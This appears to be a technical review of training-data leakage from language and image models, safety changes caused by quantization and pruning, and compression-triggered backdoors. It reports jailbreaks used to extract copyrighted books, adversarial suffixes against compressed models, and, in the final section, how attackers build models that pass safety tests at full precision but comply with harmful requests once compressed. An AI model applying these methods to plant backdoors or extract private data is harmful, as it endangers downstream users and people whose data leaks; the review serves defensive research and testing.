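The attacks may have been too weak to detect everything the models leaked. Hayes and colleagues tested this by training over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, to run LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. LiRA clearly beat guessing, so the models do retain some information about individual records. But when models made one pass through an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Few attackers could afford this on a commercial model, since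 each reference model costs about as much to train as the target.

LiRA's most confident results also need careful interpretation. Of the 1,000 records it ranked as most likely to be members of one model's training data, 713 were members, but so were about half of all the candidates. If only one candidate in a thousand were a member, a flagged record with equally strong evidence would have about a 0.25% chance of being one.

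Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract those 713 records and found that even the easiest would take about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success, which is roughly a one in 100,000 chance per try. A tester therefore needs to measure both detection and extraction, because a record can be detectable without being recoverable.

These studies suggest that low-compute membership tests detect little of the ordinary text that a model was trained on only once, but can detect a great deal in some specialised collections. A score near 0.5 from such a test isn't evidence that the model retained nothing. Developers of many popular open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen, don't publish their training data, which rules out a fair membership test of pretraining. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own records can set up a fair test of the fine-tuning by removing duplicates from the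 whole collection, then setting aside a random portion before training to serve as the non-members.

### Books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the safeguards around commercial models prevent extraction of long texts. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied directly, but the researchers had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1 first. All four models are now old, but newer ones could have the vulnerability this method tests for.

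The companies don't disclose their training data, so the evidence that a model had memorized a text was the length of the match. Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages of at least 100 words that followed the book almost word for word. As a check they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the first step failed on all four. Their best-known results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

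| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an earlier study had found Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized.

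The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, so they don't claim that Claude memorizes more than the others. They also don't claim to have extracted all the text they could. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but they recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. Its 4.0% therefore partly reflects how often it refused. They leave the copyright questions to lawyers and courts.

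A downloaded model runs without the provider's filters. In the earlier study, researchers reproduced nearly all of the same Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, where they controlled how the model chose each word.

### Email addresses from open-weight models

Personal details are shorter than book passages, so it is harder to tell whether a model memorized them or guessed them. A model asked to continue "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only addresses that appear in the training data. It gave GPT-J-6B, an open model, a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from a US company.

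Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested extraction more directly in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They found 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Pythia models' training data and prompted the models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, while the smallest model tested, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

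| Model size (weights) | Email addresses (%) | IP addresses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6 | 14.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6 | 14.2 |

The models rarely reproduced phone numbers, and model size made no clear difference to how often they did. Wang and colleagues had found almost no membership signal in models from the same family, so models can leak substantial amounts of personal information even when membership inference performs near chance.

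A low extraction rate may also be temporary. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three open-weight models by rewarding correct answers to 1,052 factual questions, none of which involved email addresses. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, excluding any address that a model could construct from the person's name using a common pattern.

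| Model | Addresses recovered before (%) | Addresses recovered after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5 | 37.0 |

Zhang and Mireshghallah also invented 100 people with made-up addresses and tracked whether training made the models guess those too. The models never recovered any of them. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) objects that apparent leaks may come from clues in the prompt, so Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked the models simply to list any Enron addresses they knew. DeepSeek-V3.1 listed 50 real ones before training and 83 after it.

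The "after" figures come from the point in training where recovery was highest, so they probably overstate the typical effect a little. The experiment also covers only one collection of emails. But DeepSeek's refusal rate didn't change while its recovery rate more than doubled. A developer who checked only refusals would have missed the leak, so the baseline measurement should come after the last round of training.

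### Training pictures from image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a caption. Many pictures fit an ordinary caption, so different starting noise leads to different pictures. If the model has memorized one picture for a caption, many samples of starting noise lead to nearly the same picture.

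In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues generated many images from each caption, looked for captions whose results were almost identical, and compared those results with the training images. They recovered near-copies of training images, including photographs of real people. The method requires many finished images for each caption, and the final check requires access to the training set.

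Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, look for signs of memorization while the model is still making the image. At each step the generator makes two noise predictions, one with the caption $c$ and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)],$$

where $w$ sets how closely the image should follow the caption. With a memorized caption the two predictions can be very far apart. Multiplying that gap by $w$ makes the image change too much in one step, and the error can build up until the finished picture looks visibly broken. Some generation methods hide the damage, but the oversized steps still occur internally.

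To detect memorized images, Huang and colleagues first measure how far an image normally moves at each generation step, using a small set of ordinary captions (50 is enough in their example). They then flag movement outside the normal range, for instance more than three standard deviations from the average. When the system flags a step, it limits the step's size and continues, so the user doesn't have to start again. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector's AUC was above 0.999, and no memorized images remained after the correction. This added about 0.01 seconds per image.

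This result is much stronger than any for language models, but the detector recognises captions that trigger memorized pictures rather than determining whether an arbitrary picture was in the training data. Memorized captions are also likely to be rare in normal use, so an operator would still need to know the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold. The correction doesn't change the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the detector.

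### Repetition, model size and length of prompt

Repetition has the clearest effect on leakage. Hayes and colleagues trained one model on a full dataset once and another of the same design on half of it twice, so both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. In another experiment, ten passes raised it from 0.573 to 0.797. The number of exact copies doesn't fully explain leakage, though. In the OLMo 2 data, GSM8K problems with worked solutions were much easier to detect than web pages, even though the average problem appeared only 1.25 times and the average web page in the test appeared nine times.

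The effect of model size on leakage depends on whether the dataset grows with the model. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models leaked more when the dataset stayed fixed, but not when it grew in proportion to the model. Subramani and colleagues' models were all trained on the same data, which is consistent with the rise with model size in their table.

Longer prompts help extraction because they identify the passage more precisely. When Subramani and colleagues shortened their prompts from 80 tokens to 40, 20 and 10, the output became less similar to the real item. Even at 10 tokens, the largest model's output had an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 is an exact match. Some of that similarity is probably due to guesswork, since many email addresses end the same way. Because prompt length affects the results, baselines measured with different prompt lengths aren't comparable.

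### Deduplication and differential privacy

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), found that it made models produce memorized text about ten times less often, with no loss of accuracy. The main extra work is searching the collection for copies. Deduplication does not guarantee protection for a record that appears only once, and it can miss personal details that recur in otherwise different documents, such as an email address at the bottom of a thousand separate messages.

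Subramani and colleagues also recommend filtering out personal details, but this is difficult because their detector often misidentified them. In the Pythia training data, about 77% of the strings it flagged as email addresses were email addresses. Only about 22% of those it flagged as phone numbers without a country code were phone numbers, so deleting every match would mostly delete other numbers.

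Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. A training method $A$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible models $S$,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. The definition limits every membership test, including those not yet invented, to a true-positive rate of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. If $\delta$ is negligible and the false-positive rate is 0.01%, no test can identify more than 0.027% of members when $\varepsilon = 1$. When $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is about 30%, which would allow a serious attack. A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

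The protection also depends on what counts as a record. If the guarantee covers single documents, a person who wrote a hundred of them has much weaker protection than someone who wrote one.

To achieve this, the developer limits how far each training example can move the weights and adds random noise to every update. Handling examples separately takes more computation, and the noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases that appear in few examples. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of risks in image generators, describes the balance between efficiency and performance as the main challenge for this and other classic privacy techniques. The developer has to make these tradeoffs during training, because nobody can add the guarantee to a finished model. Compression can't weaken the guarantee, as long as whoever compresses the model doesn't reuse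 the private records as calibration data.

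## How quantization and pruning change refusals and robustness

Compressing a model can change which requests it refuses, even when its scores on general tests barely change. Some attackers exploit this deliberately, but it also happens by accident in models nobody has tampered with. Studies from 2026 disagree about how often these accidental changes occur and whether they make models refuse more or fewer requests. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which compressed copies the studies tested and how they counted refusals.

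### Why a small error can change a refusal

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. Suppose a model gives a score of 2.0 to a first token that begins a refusal and 1.9 to "Sure". If it always picks the token with the higher score, it refuses. If rounding error from quantization lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.05, the reply begins with "Sure" and will probably comply. The same error would not change the model's answer to a test question on which the right answer led by 3.

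Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how often tiny rounding errors change the replies of three chat models with three to four billion weights. Kaya gave each model harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which puts many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed the probabilities the models gave to ordinary text, but at most 35% of the 8-bit copies' replies exactly matched the original's. The verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

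Benchmark averages also hide changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites earlier research in which quantization changed 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

Compression errors can consistently raise or lower the refusal rate when they affect the parts of the network that produce refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Copying the MLP layers, which process each token separately, restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Layers in the middle of the network mattered most. Copying more safety-trained layers sometimes reduced refusals, so the size of an error does not reliably predict its effect.

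Standard quantization methods do nothing specific to protect refusals. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that they try to keep the compressed model's numbers close to the original's and have no separate goal for safety.

### Good quality scores, fewer refusals

Many developers check a compressed model's quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about seven billion weights, seven GGUF formats, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar classed a copy as a hidden danger if its quality held to within two points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten. Nine copies qualified, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ. The table shows some of them, with quality measured by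 BERTScore, which compares a reply's meaning with that of a reference text.

| Compressed copy | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GGUF at 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

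A stricter quality threshold would not solve the problem. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

The GGUF copies did much better. As judged by another language model, their refusal rates changed by less than three percentage points at 4 bits and above, and by at most 16.4 points at 2 bits. After checking other aspects of safety, Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format.

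Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that requires less work than full safety testing. Copies that had lost refusals tended to open their replies in more varied ways and to write longer refusals. A score based on such changes flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case for full testing, and classed 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low risk. But Kadadekar set the threshold on the same copies, so anyone using the score on other models would need to recalibrate it.

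### Why studies of the same model disagree

Kaya ran two main tests, and compression affected a different model in each. In one, the researcher supplied the compliant opening described above. In the other, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the whole reply itself.

| Compressed copy | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies after a supplied opening (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks (points) |
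|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

The AWQ, GPTQ and default copies use the same number of bits but behave differently. The drop for Llama does not mean that rounding made it better at recognising harm, because its default 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Kaya had not planned the comparison on harmless requests in advance.

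To find the cause, Kaya calculated the rounding error $E$, the difference between each rounded weight and the original weight $W$, and built models with weights

$$W + aE.$$

Setting $a = 1$ gives the real 4-bit model, $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$ halves the rounding error, and $a = -1$ reverses it. The change in behaviour was roughly proportional to $a$, and the estimated effect reversed when the error did. Random errors of the same size had effects that averaged close to zero, so the pattern of rounding determined the direction of the change. At half the real error, Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points, though the probabilities it gave to ordinary text had barely changed.

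A larger model shows the same contrast between rounding and random noise. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Llama-3-8B to 4 bits. The model's compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, rose from 10.7% to 21.0%, while its perplexity rose only from 8.3 to 9.0. Random noise that pushed perplexity to 20.8 raised compliance to 16.7%.

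Each quantized copy has its own rounding error, so two copies of one model can behave differently even if their makers used the same method. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B was 20.9 percentage points lower than the original's, while the compliance rate of Kaya's was 5.2 points lower. The results may also differ because Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks.

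Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that rounding Qwen3-4B to 4 bits raised its compliance with unsafe requests from 14.7% to 19.0%, and with requests to deceive from 42.7% to 53.7%. Each test had 300 prompts, so the first increase could easily be chance, but the second probably isn't. Their AWQ copy complied with slightly fewer unsafe requests than the original. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found that the same model gave harmful answers to 4.8% of 313 forbidden requests both before and after rounding to a different 4-bit format, NF4. Across their six models, at 8 and 4 bits, that rate changed by less than three percentage points.

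A compressed model can also appear less safe because of how its replies are scored. Agnihotri and colleagues reported that 4-bit rounding raised compliance in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of the compressed model's replies were incoherent, and many got stuck repeating the same text. A reply that neither refuses nor helps may count as compliance under one scoring rule and as harmless under another. In Kaya's test with a supplied opening, harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B rose by 6.2 points according to an automated judge and by 19.4 points, plus or minus about 14, according to Kaya's own labels. Much of the difference involved replies that Kaya's length limit had cut off just as they began to comply.

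Larger models may tolerate compression better, but the evidence is mixed. In tests by Li and colleagues, 4-bit rounding changed the refusal decision on 21 of 100 prompts for Llama-3.2-1B and on 6 for Llama-3.1-8B. But it changed 18 for Mistral-7B, which is nearly as large as Llama-3.1-8B.

Li and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". Going by those figures, six of the 24 compressed copies refused fewer requests than the original, six refused the same number and 12 refused more. Only two of the changes were statistically significant, and both were increases in refusal for Llama-3.2-1B. Chance alone would produce about one significant change in 24 comparisons.

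Using fewer bits usually increases risk, but not steadily. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool use in Polish rather than refusals. An 11-billion-weight model completed 54 of 67 tasks at 8 bits, 36 at 4 bits, 48 at 3 bits and three at 2 bits. The 4-bit copy did worse than the 3-bit one, so testing a copy at one bit width doesn't establish how a copy at another will perform.

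Examining a model's internal values doesn't yet replace testing its replies. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in these values, and that shifting the values along that direction makes the model refuse more or less. Kaya found that rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B's values along this direction, but other compressed copies showed nearly the same movement with no change in behaviour. Prosvirnin and colleagues found that in several 4-bit models, words associated with compliance became more prominent internally on dangerous prompts, but the models did not give more harmful answers.

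### Pruning can add bias or remove unsafe replies

Rath and Maliakkal pruned three models and counted how often each chose the stereotypical answer to questions that don't give enough information to decide. A question might mention two people of different ages and ask which one is bad with computers, so the right answer is "unknown". Picking at random among the three options would give the stereotypical answer 33% of the time.

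Pruning half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotypical answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. That share is well above chance, so the model had not simply lost the ability to answer. At the same setting, perplexity rose by 46.5% for Gemma-2-9B and 27.6% for Phi-3.5-mini, but their shares of stereotypical answers hardly changed. Someone checking only perplexity would therefore have accepted the pruned Mistral-7B despite its new bias and doubted the other two models.

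Removing 70% of the weights increased stereotypical answers in all three models. Some of the increase probably came from general damage to the models. Gemma's share of stereotypical answers rose from 6.5% to 33.2%, almost exactly the level of random guessing, and its perplexity rose to more than seven times the original model's.

Ordinary pruning tries to keep the weights that matter for general language. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, instead looked for weights that matter mainly for unsafe replies. They calculated Wanda's importance score for each weight, which combines the weight's size with the strength of its inputs, once while the model wrote unsafe replies and once while it wrote safe ones. The ratio

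$$I = \frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}$$

is high for weights that contribute much more to unsafe replies. ($\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.) The method removes 10% of the weights in one component, recalculates the scores and repeats until it has removed about 3% of the model.

| Model | Unsafe replies (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Usefulness score |
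|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.2 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7 → 3.8 | 21.0 → 41.0 | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion weights | 24.2 → 4.3 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| LLaVA, which also reads images | 17.1 → 2.0 | 17.0 → 26.3 | 7.88 → 6.45 |

The models became much safer on these tests but refused many more harmless requests, and Mistral-7B refused nearly half of them. Removing the weights gradually was essential. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of Mistral-7B's weights in one pass, its usefulness score fell to 2.70, and 11.2% of its replies were still unsafe. A faster version of the gradual method took 455 seconds and reduced unsafe replies to 1.7%. Si and colleagues removed weights to improve safety, not to compress the models.

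### Adversarial images and text

To fool an image classifier, an attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes the model's error as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{where every } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ measures the error. The search usually relies on gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error.

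Some forms of quantization round the values passing through the network as well as the weights. This rounding can erase a tiny change to the input, but if the change has grown through several layers, rounding can push a value to the next level and make the change larger still. Ji Lin, Chuang Gan and Song Han found in *Defensive Quantization* (2019) that this amplification made conventionally quantized image classifiers more vulnerable. Their method limits how much each layer can amplify a change.

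Adversarial images made with one copy of a model can also fool other copies. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) found that these images transferred between original classifiers and their pruned and quantized copies. Images made with heavily pruned models still fooled the originals, while transfer to and from quantized models depended strongly on the precision. Both studies used classifiers far smaller than today's foundation models, so their results support testing both the original and the compressed copy, but can't be used to predict a current model's failure rate.

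Text can't be changed as subtly as the pixels in an image, so attackers often add a string of tokens to the request. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a 20-token ending that would make a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while the original refused. They used 24 requests for the search and tested the ending on 426 others. It raised the compressed copy's compliance from 44.1% to 46.2% and lowered the original's from 35.9% to 32.6%, so the attack widened the gap mostly by reducing the original's compliance. A check that only looked for phrases such as "I cannot" put the compressed copy's compliance at 80.0%, because the ending often made it start agreeably without giving harmful help.

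This experiment's search favoured endings that failed on the original, so its results don't show how often an ordinary jailbreak transfers. Kaya's counts are more useful for that. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 180 of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision. Of those, 126 (70%) also worked on the default 4-bit copy, and another 13 prompts worked only on the 4-bit copy. A tester who tried only prompts that worked on the original would have missed those 13.

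Missing gradients, which may be why Neural Cleanse failed on 8-bit models, can also make a compressed model look more robust than it is. Agnihotri and colleagues avoided this problem by making a copy of their 4-bit model with the same rounded weights stored at 16 bits. They searched for the attack on this copy, then tested it on the real 4-bit model.

### Keeping refusals intact

The simplest remedy is to round less. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change in harmful replies or compliance after correction for the number of tests. However, an 8-bit copy takes up about twice as much memory as a 4-bit one. Another option is to try a different 4-bit format. Q4_K_M did well in both Kaya's and Kadadekar's tests, though neither study found a way to predict which models it will suit.

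A developer who can retrain the model can make its refusals more resistant to rounding. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then nudged its weights by a small random amount $\beta v$ in both directions, compared the safety error $f$ at the two points, and updated the weights using

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v,$$

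where $\theta$ stands for the current weights. Moving against $g$ reduces the error measured at the nudged weights, which favours models that stay safe after small changes.

The ordinary safety training produced most of the benefit, reducing the 4-bit copy's compliance on HarmBench from 21.0% to 9.0%. In one experiment, the extra stage reduced compliance further, to 6.7%. In another, which updated only the layers most sensitive to noise and rounding, compliance stayed at 9.0%, although two other measures of harmful replies improved. The extra stage took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the ordinary training, and needed about a third of the memory. In the second experiment, the two stages together lowered the 4-bit copy's average accuracy on general tasks from 65.3% to 62.2%.

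Other methods build safety into quantization itself. *Q-realign* (2026) chooses the rounding settings so that the network's internal values for harmless prompts stay close to the originals, while those for harmful prompts move further away from them. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* steers the compressed model towards the safety-trained version of the original and away from the version before that training. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) protects the weights that matter most for fairness and safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) instead repairs a model after quantization. With any of these methods, the final test should include harmful prompts that the method did not use, as well as harmless ones to catch a model that has started refusing too much.

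### Testing both copies on the same prompts

Suppose the original refuses 480 of 500 harmful prompts and the compressed copy refuses 470. The totals alone don't show how many decisions changed, so the tester should compare the answers prompt by prompt:

| | Compressed copy refuses | Compressed copy complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 455 | 25 |
| **Original complies** | 15 | 5 |

The 460 prompts on which the copies agree reveal nothing about which one refuses more. If compression had no overall effect, each of the other 40 would be equally likely to change in either direction. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With $b$ changes one way and $c$ the other,

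$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(25-15)^2}{40} = 2.5.$$

This is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so an uneven split like this could easily be chance. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compares language models using a more cautious version of the formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That version gives 2.03 here. When only a few answers change, an exact calculation is better than either formula.

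The result doesn't show that the copies are equally safe, because the 95% confidence interval around the estimated loss of two percentage points runs from a gain of about 0.5 points to a loss of 4.5. With ten times as many prompts and the same proportions, the counts would be 250 and 150 and the statistic would be 25, which would be strong evidence of a real loss. Kaya's result for Llama was about as strong with only 400 prompts because most of the changes were in one direction. In that test, 54 prompts changed from compliance to refusal and 13 changed the other way, which gives a statistic of 25.1.

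It is therefore worth working out beforehand how small a change the test could detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for this. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% level, the change must be about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts and $\rho$ is the share of answers that differ between the copies. If 10% differ, 100 prompts can reliably detect a change of 8.9 points and 500 can detect one of 4.0. In the example above 8% differ, so detecting a two-point loss would take nearly 1,600 prompts.

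Both copies need the same prompt template, length limit and scoring method, and whoever scores the replies shouldn't know which copy produced them. An 8-bit copy is a useful control because it shows how many answers change when rounding is mild. Kaya's first comparison used the most probable token at every step, which removes random variation between runs. But deployed models usually choose tokens with some randomness, which rises with the temperature setting. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B's rate of inconsistent answers to the same prompt rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. A second comparison should therefore use the settings planned for deployment, with several replies to each prompt. McNemar's test shouldn't count these repeated replies as extra prompts, because they aren't independent.

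A perfect score on 300 independent tests also leaves a true failure rate of about 1% possible. A model with that rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million similar requests, but it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

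## Models built to misbehave only after compression

The changes in the previous section were accidental. In a quantization-conditioned backdoor, an attacker plans the change before publishing the model, and the victim triggers it by compressing the model. The attacker needs no further access after publishing and doesn't have to know who will download the model.

Compressing the model themselves does not protect users, because their own compression activates the behaviour. A volunteer who uploads a quantized copy for others would unknowingly spread the problem. Judging whether a compressed copy is safe therefore depends on knowing who published the full-precision weights and testing the copy.

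### Why full-precision tests can miss it

The block in the rounding example held the weights 0.10, 0.26, −0.60 and 0.80. Compression would still turn the first weight into 0 if it were anywhere between about −0.133 and 0.133, and the second into 0.267 if it were anywhere between about 0.133 and 0.40. Suppose a toy model refuses a harmful request when its first two weights add up to more than 0.3. A publisher releases a version in which they are 0.12 and 0.38, which add up to 0.50, so the model refuses and passes its safety test. In the compressed copy they are 0 and 0.267, which add up to less than 0.3, so it complies.

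Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe this in general terms. For a model with weights $W$ and a quantization method $Q$, they define the set

$$\mathcal{E}_Q(W) = \{W' : Q(W') = Q(W)\},$$

which contains every full-precision model that has the same compressed copy. With simple rounding, the set allows each weight its own interval. They prove that two models in one set can give different answers to the same input. An attacker can therefore look for a set whose compressed copy misbehaves and publish a member that doesn't. A real model has billions of intervals to work with instead of two.

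### From simple rounding to the formats people use

Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on small image classifiers. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended them to language models and three simple rounding formats: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and NF4 and FP4, which use 4. The attack worked in all three formats with a single published model. The table gives the percentage of code completions without security flaws, in tests covering four kinds of flaw in Python programs.

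| Model | Original (%) | Attacker's version, full precision (%) | Same, 8-bit (%) | Same, NF4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 16.1 |
| Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 22.2 |

Three of the four doctored models looked safer than the originals at full precision, which would make them more attractive to a careful user. Ordinary quality tests showed little sign of tampering. For example, the 8-bit StarCoder-3b solved 19.8% of a set of programming problems, compared with 20.2% for the untouched original. Rounding to 8 bits was no safer than rounding to 4, although 8-bit rounding had caused little accidental change in Kaya's tests.

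Some models are easier to exploit than others. In these formats, the largest weight in a block sets the spacing of the levels, so a model with more large weights has wider intervals. Phi-2's intervals were almost twice as wide as StarCoder-1b's. Phi-2's largest gap between full-precision and compressed security rates was 80 percentage points, compared with 56 for StarCoder-1b.

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that approximate intervals are enough to attack GGUF formats. These formats had looked harder to attack because the software searches for a good scale for each small group of weights. Changing one weight can therefore affect how the others round, so nobody can calculate exact intervals in advance. The researchers prepared one version of Llama-3.1-8B to target nine GGUF formats at once. All of its code completions passed the security check at full precision,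 but only 11% to 44% passed after compression. A separate test used Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format that had done well against accidental changes. Llama-3.2-3B complied with none of the harmful requests at full precision and 75% of them after compression. Three other small models complied with more than 90% after compression.

That attack carried over only partly to GPTQ. In a small Qwen model, 4-bit GPTQ reduced the share of secure completions from 96.0% to 42.6%, but an attempt to make the model advertise McDonald's worked in only 1.1% of replies.

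Attacks triggered by pruning need a different approach from those triggered by quantization, because pruning deletes weights instead of rounding them. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts the harmful behaviour in weights that pruning is likely to keep and cancels it out with weights that pruning is likely to remove. Pruning then deletes the cancelling weights, and the harmful behaviour appears. An attacker can guess which weights will be removed because common pruning methods rank them in similar ways.

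The researchers tested five models with three pruning methods. When they removed half the weights of the doctored Qwen2.5-7B with Wanda, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 9.3% to 93.0%. Pruning the untouched model the same way raised compliance from 7.7% to 22.0%, so ordinary pruning damage explains only a small part of the increase. The attack was less effective with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. With half its weights removed, the doctored Llama-3.1-8B inserted an advertisement in 34.0% of its replies after SparseGPT and 98.8% after Wanda.

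*Widening the Gap* (2026) extended these attacks to AWQ, GPTQ and the I-quants, another group of GGUF formats. Its method uses outliers, which are a few extremely large weights. If the 0.80 in the example block were 8, the lowest level above zero would be about 2.67, and the other three weights would all round to 0. An attacker can therefore choose which weights round to 0 by placing outliers carefully.

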